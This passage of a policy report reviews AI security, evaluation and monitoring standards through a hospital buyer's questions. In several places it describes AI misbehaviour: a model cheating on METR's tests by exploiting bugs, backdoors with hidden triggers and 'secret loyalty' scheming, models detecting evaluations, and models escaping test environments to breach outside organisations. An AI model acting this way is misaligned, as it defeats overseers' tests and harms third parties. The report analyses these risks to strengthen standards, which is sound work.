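The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks distinctive to AI, but no provision names it. It falls under a general requirement to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Depending on how strictly assessors read that requirement, they might fail every language model on the market, since none can resist every malicious prompt, or accept any developer that had installed a filter. The requirement to limit a system's permissions is probably more useful, because an assessor can check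 it. For example, a malicious letter can't make a model email patients' records to a stranger if the model can't send emails.

Some provisions that a buyer would want to be binding are only advisory. Operators must keep logs but are only advised to read them. Developers must test a model's security before release, but using independent testers and passing the findings on to operators are both optional. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Operators do have to tell users before updating a model, so the hospital would at least get some warning.

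Two companion documents are meant to make the requirements easier to apply. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement them. It grew out of a guide that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned after organisations asked for help applying the British code, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. TS 104 216 covers conformity assessment, and techUK described it as still in development in January 2026.

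TS 104 216 matters more to a buyer, because an assessor needs some way to decide what "proportionate" means. Even when complete, it will not automatically be part of the test. EN 304 223 lists it as a reference that users may find helpful, and requires no other document for conformity. A developer therefore doesn't need to follow ISO/IEC 27001, even though many of the protections around a model's weights will be ordinary information security.

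### Other standards and drafts

The most concrete of the newer documents is ETSI's TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for the computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts. It also covers hardware-bound decryption, which ties the key for an encrypted model to particular equipment so that a copied file cannot be decrypted elsewhere. The platform should also prevent customers who share AI chips from reaching each other's work and detect attempts to extract information through the model's answers.

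TS 104 033 includes a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. An investigator could use this record to trace a compromised model back to its sources. The specification would therefore fill some of the gaps in EN 304 223, at least for a developer that applies both. Because it is a technical specification, it needed only the approval of the ETSI committee that drafted it, so it carries less authority than a European standard.

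ISO/IEC 27090 has the widest reach of these documents because it is international, and its subjects include data poisoning and model theft. A security team can use it to find threats the team has overlooked. But it contains only guidance, so a buyer has no clear way to tell whether a supplier meets it.

The European draft prEN 18282 is more likely to gain legal force. It covers technical and organisational measures against attacks such as data poisoning, poisoning of ready-made components, and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* also mentions "objective criteria", which EN 304 223 largely lacks. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) states that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity and is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service.

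Work on prEN 18282 began in October 2024, and the public enquiry closed on 15 July 2026. To speed up standards for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, developers will get a standard sooner, but it may have known faults. Developers who follow it would still not be presumed to comply with the AI Act until the Commission cited the standard.

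The focus of prEN 18282 on high-risk systems also limits what it can do for frontier models. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as in recruitment or medical devices, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that sells a recruitment tool may therefore need the standard more than a frontier developer whose model weights a foreign government wants to steal.

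EN 304 223 does not have this kind of legal force. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. This could change, in Europe or elsewhere. Australia based its mandatory security rules for smart devices, which took effect in March 2026, on an earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. Several Australian government bodies are members of ETSI, so Australia could plausibly do the same for AI.

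In the United States, NIST is adapting two documents that security teams already use. One is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security goals, which NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies to AI. The profile's preliminary draft, issued in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting against attacks that use AI, so only part of it concerns the theft or alteration of models.

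NIST's control overlays, which it proposed in August 2025, are more detailed. They adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular situations, such as a company using an AI agent or a developer building a model. Neither the profile nor the overlays bind private companies by themselves, but US federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue, so the overlays could apply to developers through government contracts.

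### Could a conforming developer withstand a state?

To answer this, a buyer needs a scale that links protections to attackers. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed one in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels:

1. Protection that should stop amateurs.
2. Protection that should stop skilled individuals or small groups who put limited effort into an attack.
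3. Protection that should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
4. Protection that should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
5. Protection that should stop those agencies when the theft is one of their top priorities.

This is the kind of information the hospital wanted. A claim to have reached level 3 is clear enough for an expert to check, while a claim to have "proportionate protections" is much harder to check because it depends on what the developer was worried about.

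Two developers could both plausibly claim to follow EN 304 223 while protecting their model weights very differently. One might encrypt its weights and keep them on company servers, where 200 employees can copy them. The other might keep them on isolated machines, require two people to approve any transfer, and use hardware that decrypts the weights only on approved chips. Both would have an inventory, a separate training environment, a recovery plan and a written threat assessment.

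The standard requires developers to give people no more access than they need, but it does not say how many people is too many. If an assessor objected to 200, the first developer could insist that all of them have a reason for access. The two developers' certificates would look the same, although the first might struggle to stop a bribed employee and the second would be a much harder target. Even the second developer's measures might fail against a determined state.

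So conformity would not show that a developer can withstand a well-funded state. The developer might well be able to, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere else. The standard also leaves several practical matters open:

- how quickly the developer must notice an attempt to copy the weights
- how skilled the security testers must be, and how long they have
- what result counts as a pass
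- how to protect the weights while the model is running, when they are harder to keep encrypted

There is a good case for leaving so much open, because EN 304 223 is a baseline for everyone from frontier developers to small firms that adapt a free model to answer customers' questions. It would be absurd to require a small firm to withstand a foreign intelligence service, and the firm would probably ignore the standard altogether. ETSI also warns that AI systems will remain at a higher level of risk even after their operators apply controls.

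The standard relies on companies to decide when they need more than the baseline. Under it, system operators choose their controls partly by cost and by their own tolerance for risk. That is sensible when the operator bears the loss, but if someone steals a frontier model and uses it to attack hospitals, much of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

A baseline could stay flexible and still give buyers more information. ETSI could, for example, add levels like RAND's and require each developer to declare which one it meets. Level 1 or 2 would be reasonable for a small firm, but a government buying a model for intelligence work would know to look for a higher level.

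### What the highest level would take

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society about what the field should do next, then held a workshop to refine and rank the proposals. More than 20 people contributed. Several of the highly ranked proposals relate to protection from states.

One is confidential computing, which protects weights and other data while the computer is using them. The hardware decrypts the data only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Another is a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights. These were fourth and eighth in the importance ranking, and both would make a stolen administrator password much less useful.

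The top priority, though, was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and the second was better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The paper also calls for governments to share classified intelligence with developers and to help pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. A standard can require a developer to vet its engineers, but only a government can check them against intelligence files. A developer may therefore be unable to reach level 5 without government help, even if it complies fully with a standard.

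Gekker and colleagues also want technical standards with "measurable security baselines". For monitoring, such a baseline might limit how long a developer takes to detect theft and how often its system raises false alarms. Testers could stage 20 attempts to copy the weights, and the developer might have to detect 19 of them within ten minutes while raising no more than five false alarms a week. Both limits are necessary because staff will soon stop paying attention to a system that catches every theft by raising the alarm over every file transfer.

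Such numbers would be hard to choose. A ten-minute delay is reasonable only if copying the weights takes much longer than that, which depends on file size and connection speed. A committee might do better to require developers to detect a theft before a given share of the weights has left the building. That would also encourage developers to slow the connections through which the weights could leave.

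Technical standards did not make the top ten for importance, although protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh. Specifications for top-tier "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, came second for cost-effectiveness. The red-teaming result calls for some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. The argument for expert attacks doesn't depend on the ranking, because a developer can hardly show that it can withstand skilled attackers without letting some try.

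### Tampering that nobody notices

RAND's security levels cover theft. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering lacks an equivalent framework that sets out the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete advice on defence. EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 both cover tampering, so there is more guidance than this may suggest. But EN 304 223 doesn't grade protection against tampering, and Banerjee and Aarne's main complaint seems right.

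An attacker can tamper with a model through sabotage or subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, which is fairly easy to detect because the model's scores fall. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests, though the model may otherwise work perfectly well.

The easiest form of subversion to detect is a general political bias, since evaluators can ask the model about politics. A backdoor is harder to detect because it stays hidden until the trigger appears. The most serious form would be a "secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this but future ones may have them.

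Triggers are a serious problem for anyone writing a test. An attacker could choose a string of characters that would never come up by chance, so an evaluator might ask millions of questions without finding it. The attacker could also require two triggers at once, such as a coding style typical of American software and the name of a particular company. The developer's engineers might see the first every day but never see the second.

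Under the proposed defence, the developer secures the computers used for training, checks the training data, examines the finished model for signs of tampering, and monitors it in use to block harmful actions. The monitoring is a safeguard in case the other measures fail. It could also help if the attacker is an AI agent, including one that has escaped from its test environment.

Only some of these defences are developed enough to be standardised now. A standards committee could require access controls, tamper-proof logs and records of where data came from, because auditors know how to check them. There is no reliable way yet to prove that a model has no backdoor, so the committee could at most require developers to carry out certain searches and report what they found.

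Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary best-practice frameworks with detailed technical guidance on all of this. They limit their proposals to frontier models, to spare smaller developers the cost. They also propose a centre where developers and US security agencies can share intelligence about threats, and new government research programmes on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems. Other countries might be wary of guidance that relied heavily on American intelligence agencies, but an international committee could still use the technical parts.

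Their most practical suggestion may be to have experts attempt these attacks. Government teams would attack developers' infrastructure, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. If the developer's auditors didn't know which models had backdoors, the exercise would show how many they found and how often they wrongly flagged clean ones. A committee could then base a requirement on what auditors can achieve.

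## Which standards govern how AI models are evaluated?

The hospital board's second question was whether to trust the test results in the sales brochure. Since late 2025, government institutes and standards bodies have published many documents on testing AI, including an international specification. Most of them list what evaluators should decide and record, but leave the decisions to the evaluators. Two competent laboratories could therefore follow the same document, test the same model and report very different scores.

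### How an evaluator's choices change the score

A brochure reports that an AI model scored 94% on a set of medical exam questions. To get that figure, someone chose what to measure, picked the questions, wrote the prompt and decided which tools the model could use. They also decided how many attempts it got, how to mark its answers and what to do if it cheated. Changing any of these choices could have changed the score.

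What a test is supposed to measure is called its construct, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, give the example of Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but a user can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. The test was therefore much better evidence about the model as released than about the harm people could do with it.

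Even when everyone agrees on what a test should measure, the results depend on which questions it uses. A model that saw the questions in training may remember the answers. If the questions are too easy, every good model scores close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes removing tasks with known marking errors from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Almost all the agents then scored better at predicting their own success, because the faulty answer key had made some of them look overconfident when they were right.

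Elicitation can make a score understate a model's ability if the prompt is poor, or overstate it if the evaluator does too much tuning. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will typically get about 69%, purely by luck. The same prompt would score about 60% on new questions.

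Giving a model tools can change what a test measures. NIST reports that models with internet access have looked up the answers to cybersecurity exercises, so their scores partly reflect their skill at searching.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and gets five attempts per task. It will score about 83% if one success is enough, and about 16% if it has to succeed in most of its attempts. Its average over all attempts is 30%. All three figures are accurate, and a developer can advertise whichever it prefers. A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best might reasonably care about the 83%, but the 30% is more relevant to the hospital because it sends each patient only one letter.

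Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's failures follow a pattern. Suppose two models each get 90% of letters right. One always fails on patients with kidney disease, so doctors can write those letters themselves. The other fails on different patients each time, so doctors have to check every letter. The Princeton University researchers argue that evaluators should report this difference.

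### One model, three time horizons

Cheating caused one of the largest recent differences between scores for the same model. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results from one set of tests.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. It does not mean how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

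Under METR's definition, a model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate for the model therefore depended on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
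|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although the model did exactly the same things in each case. The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while the highest would make it look far ahead.

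None of the three rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success is worse, because finding the answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

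METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores. That seems a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI, whose model was being tested, supplied those scores.

Even if a standard specified which rule to use, two laboratories might detect different amounts of cheating. Under METR's usual rule, a laboratory that missed half the cheating would report a longer time horizon than one that caught it all. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A standard would therefore do better to require results under all three rules, along with the number of attempts affected and how the cheating was detected. Where possible, the laboratory should also close the loophole and rerun the task,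 because only that would show whether the model can complete it without cheating.

NIST makes a distinction that is useful for writing evaluation rules. "Solution contamination" means the model gets information that gives away the answer. "Grader gaming" means it exploits a weakness in the scoring to earn marks without doing the task as intended. A laboratory can deal with contamination by removing access to the answers, but it needs a better scoring system to deal with gaming.

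### What two laboratories would have to agree on

For two laboratories to report the same number, a standard would have to fix everything that could change it by much:

- the exact version of the model, who hosts it, and whether its safeguards are on
- the questions or tasks, and the version of the answer key
- the tools, the internet access and the limit on computing
- the number of attempts, and how to combine them into a score
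- who or what marks the answers, and under which instructions
- what counts as cheating, how to look for it and how to score it
- how to calculate the margin of error

The scores would still differ by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the scores from two laboratories that do everything identically will differ by seven points or more about a third of the time. The standard would have to set an acceptable difference, or require enough questions to make the difference small.

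Prompts are harder to standardise, because the same prompt may suit one model and confuse another. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies, completed guidance called *Best Practice*. It recommends that evaluators always mark different models' answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a model's answers to a poor prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a good one.

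A standard could deal with this by requiring two results, one from a common prompt and one from the best prompt an evaluator could find within a fixed budget of time and computing. The gap between them would show buyers how much the model's performance depends on careful prompting.

The standard should let evaluators choose what to measure, because a hospital and an intelligence agency need to know different things. It should also let them use their own software as long as it gives the same results on a set of reference cases.

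### The Network's guidance, step by step

The Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to mark the answers. The hospital group, for example, could hire one to check the model it uses for discharge letters.

The evaluator begins by writing down why the hospital wants the test and what exactly it should measure. "Quality of letters" is too vague, but she can test "the share of letters that include every current medicine". She should measure each skill separately, so a missing medicine and a missing follow-up appointment would count towards different scores. She should also explain how the test relates to real use and consider a human comparison, such as the number of omissions in letters doctors write themselves.

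She then looks for an existing test. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running evaluations, come with many public benchmarks. She reads some of the questions and checks how hard and varied they are, how many there are, and whether the model could have seen them in training. The medical exam in the brochure would probably fail at this stage. If she can't find a better test, the guidance doesn't help much further, because it doesn't cover building a new one.

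Next, the evaluator decides whether software should do the marking. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a computer can mark easily. A program can check whether a letter names a medicine, but it has more trouble judging whether a patient would understand the instructions. If the evaluator uses another language model for marking, she should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample.

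Her plan for the test should reflect how the hospital will use the model and stay within the budget. She can then adjust the prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability, which is where the Network's advice is most specific. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
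- 20–30% for the final result, which the evaluator should not look at before then

Under this rule, the evaluator who turned 60% into 69% by choosing the best of 20 prompts would no longer get the inflated score, because her final score would come from questions she had not used to choose the prompt. However, the rule makes scores on a small test less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions remain for the final result, chance will typically move a score of 60% by about ten points, compared with about five points for the full set. The Network accepts that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

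An evaluator should record every setting that could affect the model's answers, including how much reasoning the model does before it replies and which company hosts it. Companies that host the same model sometimes run it in ways that make it noticeably better or worse. Even with its randomness setting at zero, the model may not give the same answer twice.

The steps on code and running the test are mostly routine good practice. She numbers each version of the test, runs a small trial to catch mistakes before the full run, and keeps full logs of the model's answers and the marker's decisions. She then reads some of the transcripts, looking for cheating, misunderstood instructions, refusals, and signs that the model has recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Comparing her early results with the developer's published scores may show that her copy of the model is badly configured. Finally,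 she reports the result with its margin of error.

A new evaluator who followed this sensible advice would avoid many common mistakes. But nearly all of it describes what evaluators "should" do, with no minimum that an assessor could check. The Network also does not say what an evaluator on a tight budget should do first, which is a problem for the small firms most likely to need the guidance.

The exclusions are more serious. The guidance does not cover:

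- agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools to carry out a series of steps
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search
- safeguard testing, in which evaluators try to get round a model's defences
- assessments of specialised work that only an expert can judge
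- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that goes beyond fixed benchmarks
- building new evaluations
- interpreting the results

Much of the testing for serious risks falls outside the Network's guidance, including uplift studies, which test whether a model helps a novice to make a weapon, and agentic tests, such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Network does advise evaluators to look for cheating and prevent it, but it doesn't tell them how to score it, so an evaluator could follow its advice and still report 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for Sol.

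The Network plans to address some of this in further guidance, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three members have also published papers on unsettled questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system, such as the hospital's letter-writing software, rather than the model inside it. France's institute recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. Canada's recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold details that would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test.

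Members have had more trouble agreeing on how to report results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records support for common report templates but no consensus on how flexible they should be. A fairly rigid template would suit the hospital best, because it could compare two suppliers' reports and see what each had left out.

### NIST's draft and its critics

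The Network drew heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing from CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates advanced models. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's July guidance still cited the January draft.

The two documents cover the same kind of test and much the same steps. The main addition in NIST AI 800-2 is a section on analysing and reporting results. It says evaluators should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and should qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A brochure that followed this advice would have to explain what a score of 94% on a medical exam does and doesn't show about how well the model handles discharge letters.

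NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the Network's early consensus as reflecting much of CAISI's own work, including this draft. The similarity between the documents is therefore weaker evidence of good practice than if two groups had reached the same view independently.

The Princeton University researchers like the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on what models can do and gives too little coverage to how reliably they do it. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Some agents handled a real technical fault well but failed when given a reworded instruction with the same meaning.

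The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, reword the prompts, introduce faults on purpose and check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. They call their results preliminary, and newer models may do better. The stronger objection is cost, because running each task five times with three different wordings means 15 runs instead of one. The researchers distinguish between assisting people and replacing them, which suggests a compromise. A modest test may be enough if a doctor checks every letter the model writes, since 90% accuracy may still save time, but the hospital needs much stronger evidence if the letters go straight to patients.

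NIST is also working on narrower problems. NIST AI 800-3 describes a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme called AITE, which will initially cover models that handle images as well as text. AITE uses test data that the models have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This protects against memorised answers better than asking developers what was in their training data.

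NIST released another draft, NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations and is open for comment until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It could help the hospital's evaluator with what the Network's guidance does not cover. But if every hospital designs its own test, developers will have no common score to report.

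### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and the IEC are writing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, in November 2025. It contains both requirements and guidance, and adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. Under this standard, testers choose techniques based on the risks of the particular system. This should help a company decide which kinds of test to run, but it does not set a fixed procedure for measuring how well a frontier model writes code.

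The other parts in the table are less advanced. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the testing and certification company SGS, listed Part 3 as a draft and Part 7 as under development in January 2026. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed Part 8 and that SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, considered it at a meeting in Singapore in April.

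| Part | Subject | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods | Draft, January 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality of generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text | Registered project with a working draft, June 2026 |

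All four are Technical Specifications, not full international standards. Part 8 is the most relevant to the hospital because the hospital's software takes in and produces text. Part 8's planned scope also includes methods for analysing and interpreting results, which the Network left out. ISO intends Part 8 to build on the red-teaming methods in Part 7, so slow progress on Part 7 could delay it. Part 7 is meant to give "technology-agnostic" guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming tests, so it may include little about weaknesses specific to language models.

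### Validity and reproducibility in the EU

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more general. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes.

Paskov and colleagues define all three terms. A test has internal validity if its result is true within the test and isn't an accident of the wording or a small sample. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to what happens elsewhere. It is reproducible if someone else gets consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The hospital's 94% might easily be reproducible and internally valid, and still be little guide to performance on discharge letters.

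These demands do not come close to specifying a test method, as METR's 11.3-hour figure illustrates. Another laboratory that scored the same transcripts under the same rule should get the same figure, so the result could be reproducible even though METR doesn't trust it. An assessor would still have to decide how much evidence of validity is enough.

In 2024, before the code existed, Paskov and colleagues proposed a way to fill in the detail. They noted that the EU's AI Act required evaluations of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but that no standards existed for doing them well. They suggested rules on sample sizes, strong elicitation, and records of the software and hardware. They worried that fixed rules would soon be out of date, so they wanted a taskforce of independent researchers to maintain them. The taskforce could have sat within the AI Act's scientific panel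 or its advisory forum. The forum includes CEN, whose cooperation with ISO might have helped the taskforce's rules get adopted internationally.

The EU is not known to have created the taskforce. Its code includes three of the four properties that Paskov and colleagues wanted, but this doesn't prove that they influenced the code, because all three are ordinary scientific ideas. The code omits the fourth, portability, which means that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment. This omission is significant because, under the AI Act, the developer, the Commission's AI Office and independent experts may all evaluate the same model. If the AI Office can't run the developer's test, it has to take the result on trust or build its own test.

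### Auditing the developers, and then the auditors

Most buyers will never be able to judge an evaluation themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors do it for them, with access to information that developers keep from the public. The auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

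The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

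METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why buyers could use such a scale, since the words "independently evaluated" would not tell them how much access METR had or how much control OpenAI kept over publication. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and shared information about internal incidents, which is more than most outsiders get. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

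A buyer would learn from an assurance level what the auditor could see and verify, but not whether the tests were good. Even an AAL-4 audit would therefore need a rule for how to score cheating.

Brundage and colleagues also want a programme to accredit auditors, with different tiers and specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme. It would be modelled on the body that regulates the auditors of American listed companies, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting their new job.

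Audit findings would also lapse once the facts behind them changed. An update to the model, for example, could trigger a new review. This would suit AI much better than a three-year certificate.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to scrutinise who would set the auditors' standards, but developers have an even stronger conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models.

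### Keeping a test inside the laboratory

To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators may give it tools and a target and switch off its safeguards. If the test environment has a gap, the model may act on computers unrelated to the test. In 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to PYMNTS. In July that year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

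Existing guidance includes little on how to stop a model escaping its test environment. EN 304 223, the European standard on AI cybersecurity, requires separate environments for developing and tuning models. That helps to keep attackers out, but a test of a model's hacking ability also needs to contain the model. The Network advises evaluators to turn off internet access where they don't need it and to isolate the test carefully, but mainly to stop models cheating. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, for how to set up agents' test environments.

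A containment requirement could specify:

- no outside connections by default, with a written reason for every exception
- no working passwords or real customer data in the test environment
- limits on communication between copies of the model
- a check before the test, in which someone other than its designer looks for a way out
- monitoring from outside the environment, with logs that the model can't alter
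- a named person with the authority to stop the test, and a maximum time for doing so
- a deadline for warning anyone whose systems the model has reached

The requirements should become stricter as models become more capable, and further so when evaluators turn the safeguards off. A model answering multiple-choice questions without tools needs very few of them. The standard should also assign responsibility for each measure, since an outside evaluator may run the tools on its own machines while the model runs on the developer's.

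This may be one of the easier parts of evaluation to standardise, because an assessor can try a forbidden connection and see whether it works. It is much harder to decide whether a medical exam measures the ability to write a good letter.

In a hacking test with the safeguards off, it is better to accept a less realistic result than to leave a connection open, because the people on the other end have not agreed to take part. The loss of realism is the main argument against strict containment. Some tasks need websites, and a model that notices it is working with imitations may behave differently, which would make the results a poorer guide to real use. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building better imitations, though that costs money and won't always work.

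## Which standards govern monitoring after an AI model is released?

The hospital board's third question was who would notice if the model failed in use. An international standard on what AI systems should log has reached its final draft, and the EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents. Neither specifies how often the hospital's supplier should check the letters, or how many bad ones should lead someone to switch the service off.

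### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the model leaves out a vital medicine once in every 100,000 letters, and the developer tests it on 10,000 letters before release. The chance that the fault appears in none of them is about 90% (0.99999^10,000), so the developer will probably release the model without seeing it. If hospitals then use the model for a million letters a day, it will make the mistake about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before release, the developer would need to test about 300,000 letters and have every one checked.

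Live use produces enough letters to expose the fault, but finding it is still hard. A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of the million letters each day will see the mistake about once every 100 days. An automatic check could read every letter, but if it catches nine in ten of the mistakes and wrongly flags one good letter in a thousand, it will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Staff would then read over 100 letters for each mistake they found. As with detecting theft of the weights, a standard would have to limit false alarms as well as missed failures.

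Some failures don't appear in testing because conditions change afterwards. A hospital may start using its AI software in children's wards, or the developer may update the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues also note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in tests.

### What practitioners told NIST

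NIST AI 800-4 is a report from CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models. It records what practitioners find difficult about monitoring, but it is neither a standard nor guidance and recommends no particular method.

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two were by invitation, one for 33 people from US federal agencies and the other for 26 outside experts. The third had 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring. CAISI also reviewed 87 papers, none published after June 2025, so the evidence predates the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

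| Kind of monitoring | What it might catch at the hospital | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Letters omit medicines after an update | No systematic way to compare models; no settled baselines or thresholds; gradual decline is hard to detect; few reliable reference answers; long-term tracking takes effort |
| Operational: is the service consistent? | Letters arrive late or not at all | Costs beyond computing go untracked; logs are scattered across many machines |
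| Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Doctors stop checking the letters | Little research on how people and AI influence each other; little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how they behave; usage data is underused; feedback is hard to collect |
| Security: can it resist attack and misuse? | A referral letter contains hidden instructions | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
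| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | The supplier keeps patient records longer than the law allows | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; the rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Patients with poor English get worse care | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss widespread harm; the effects of open-weight models are hard to follow |

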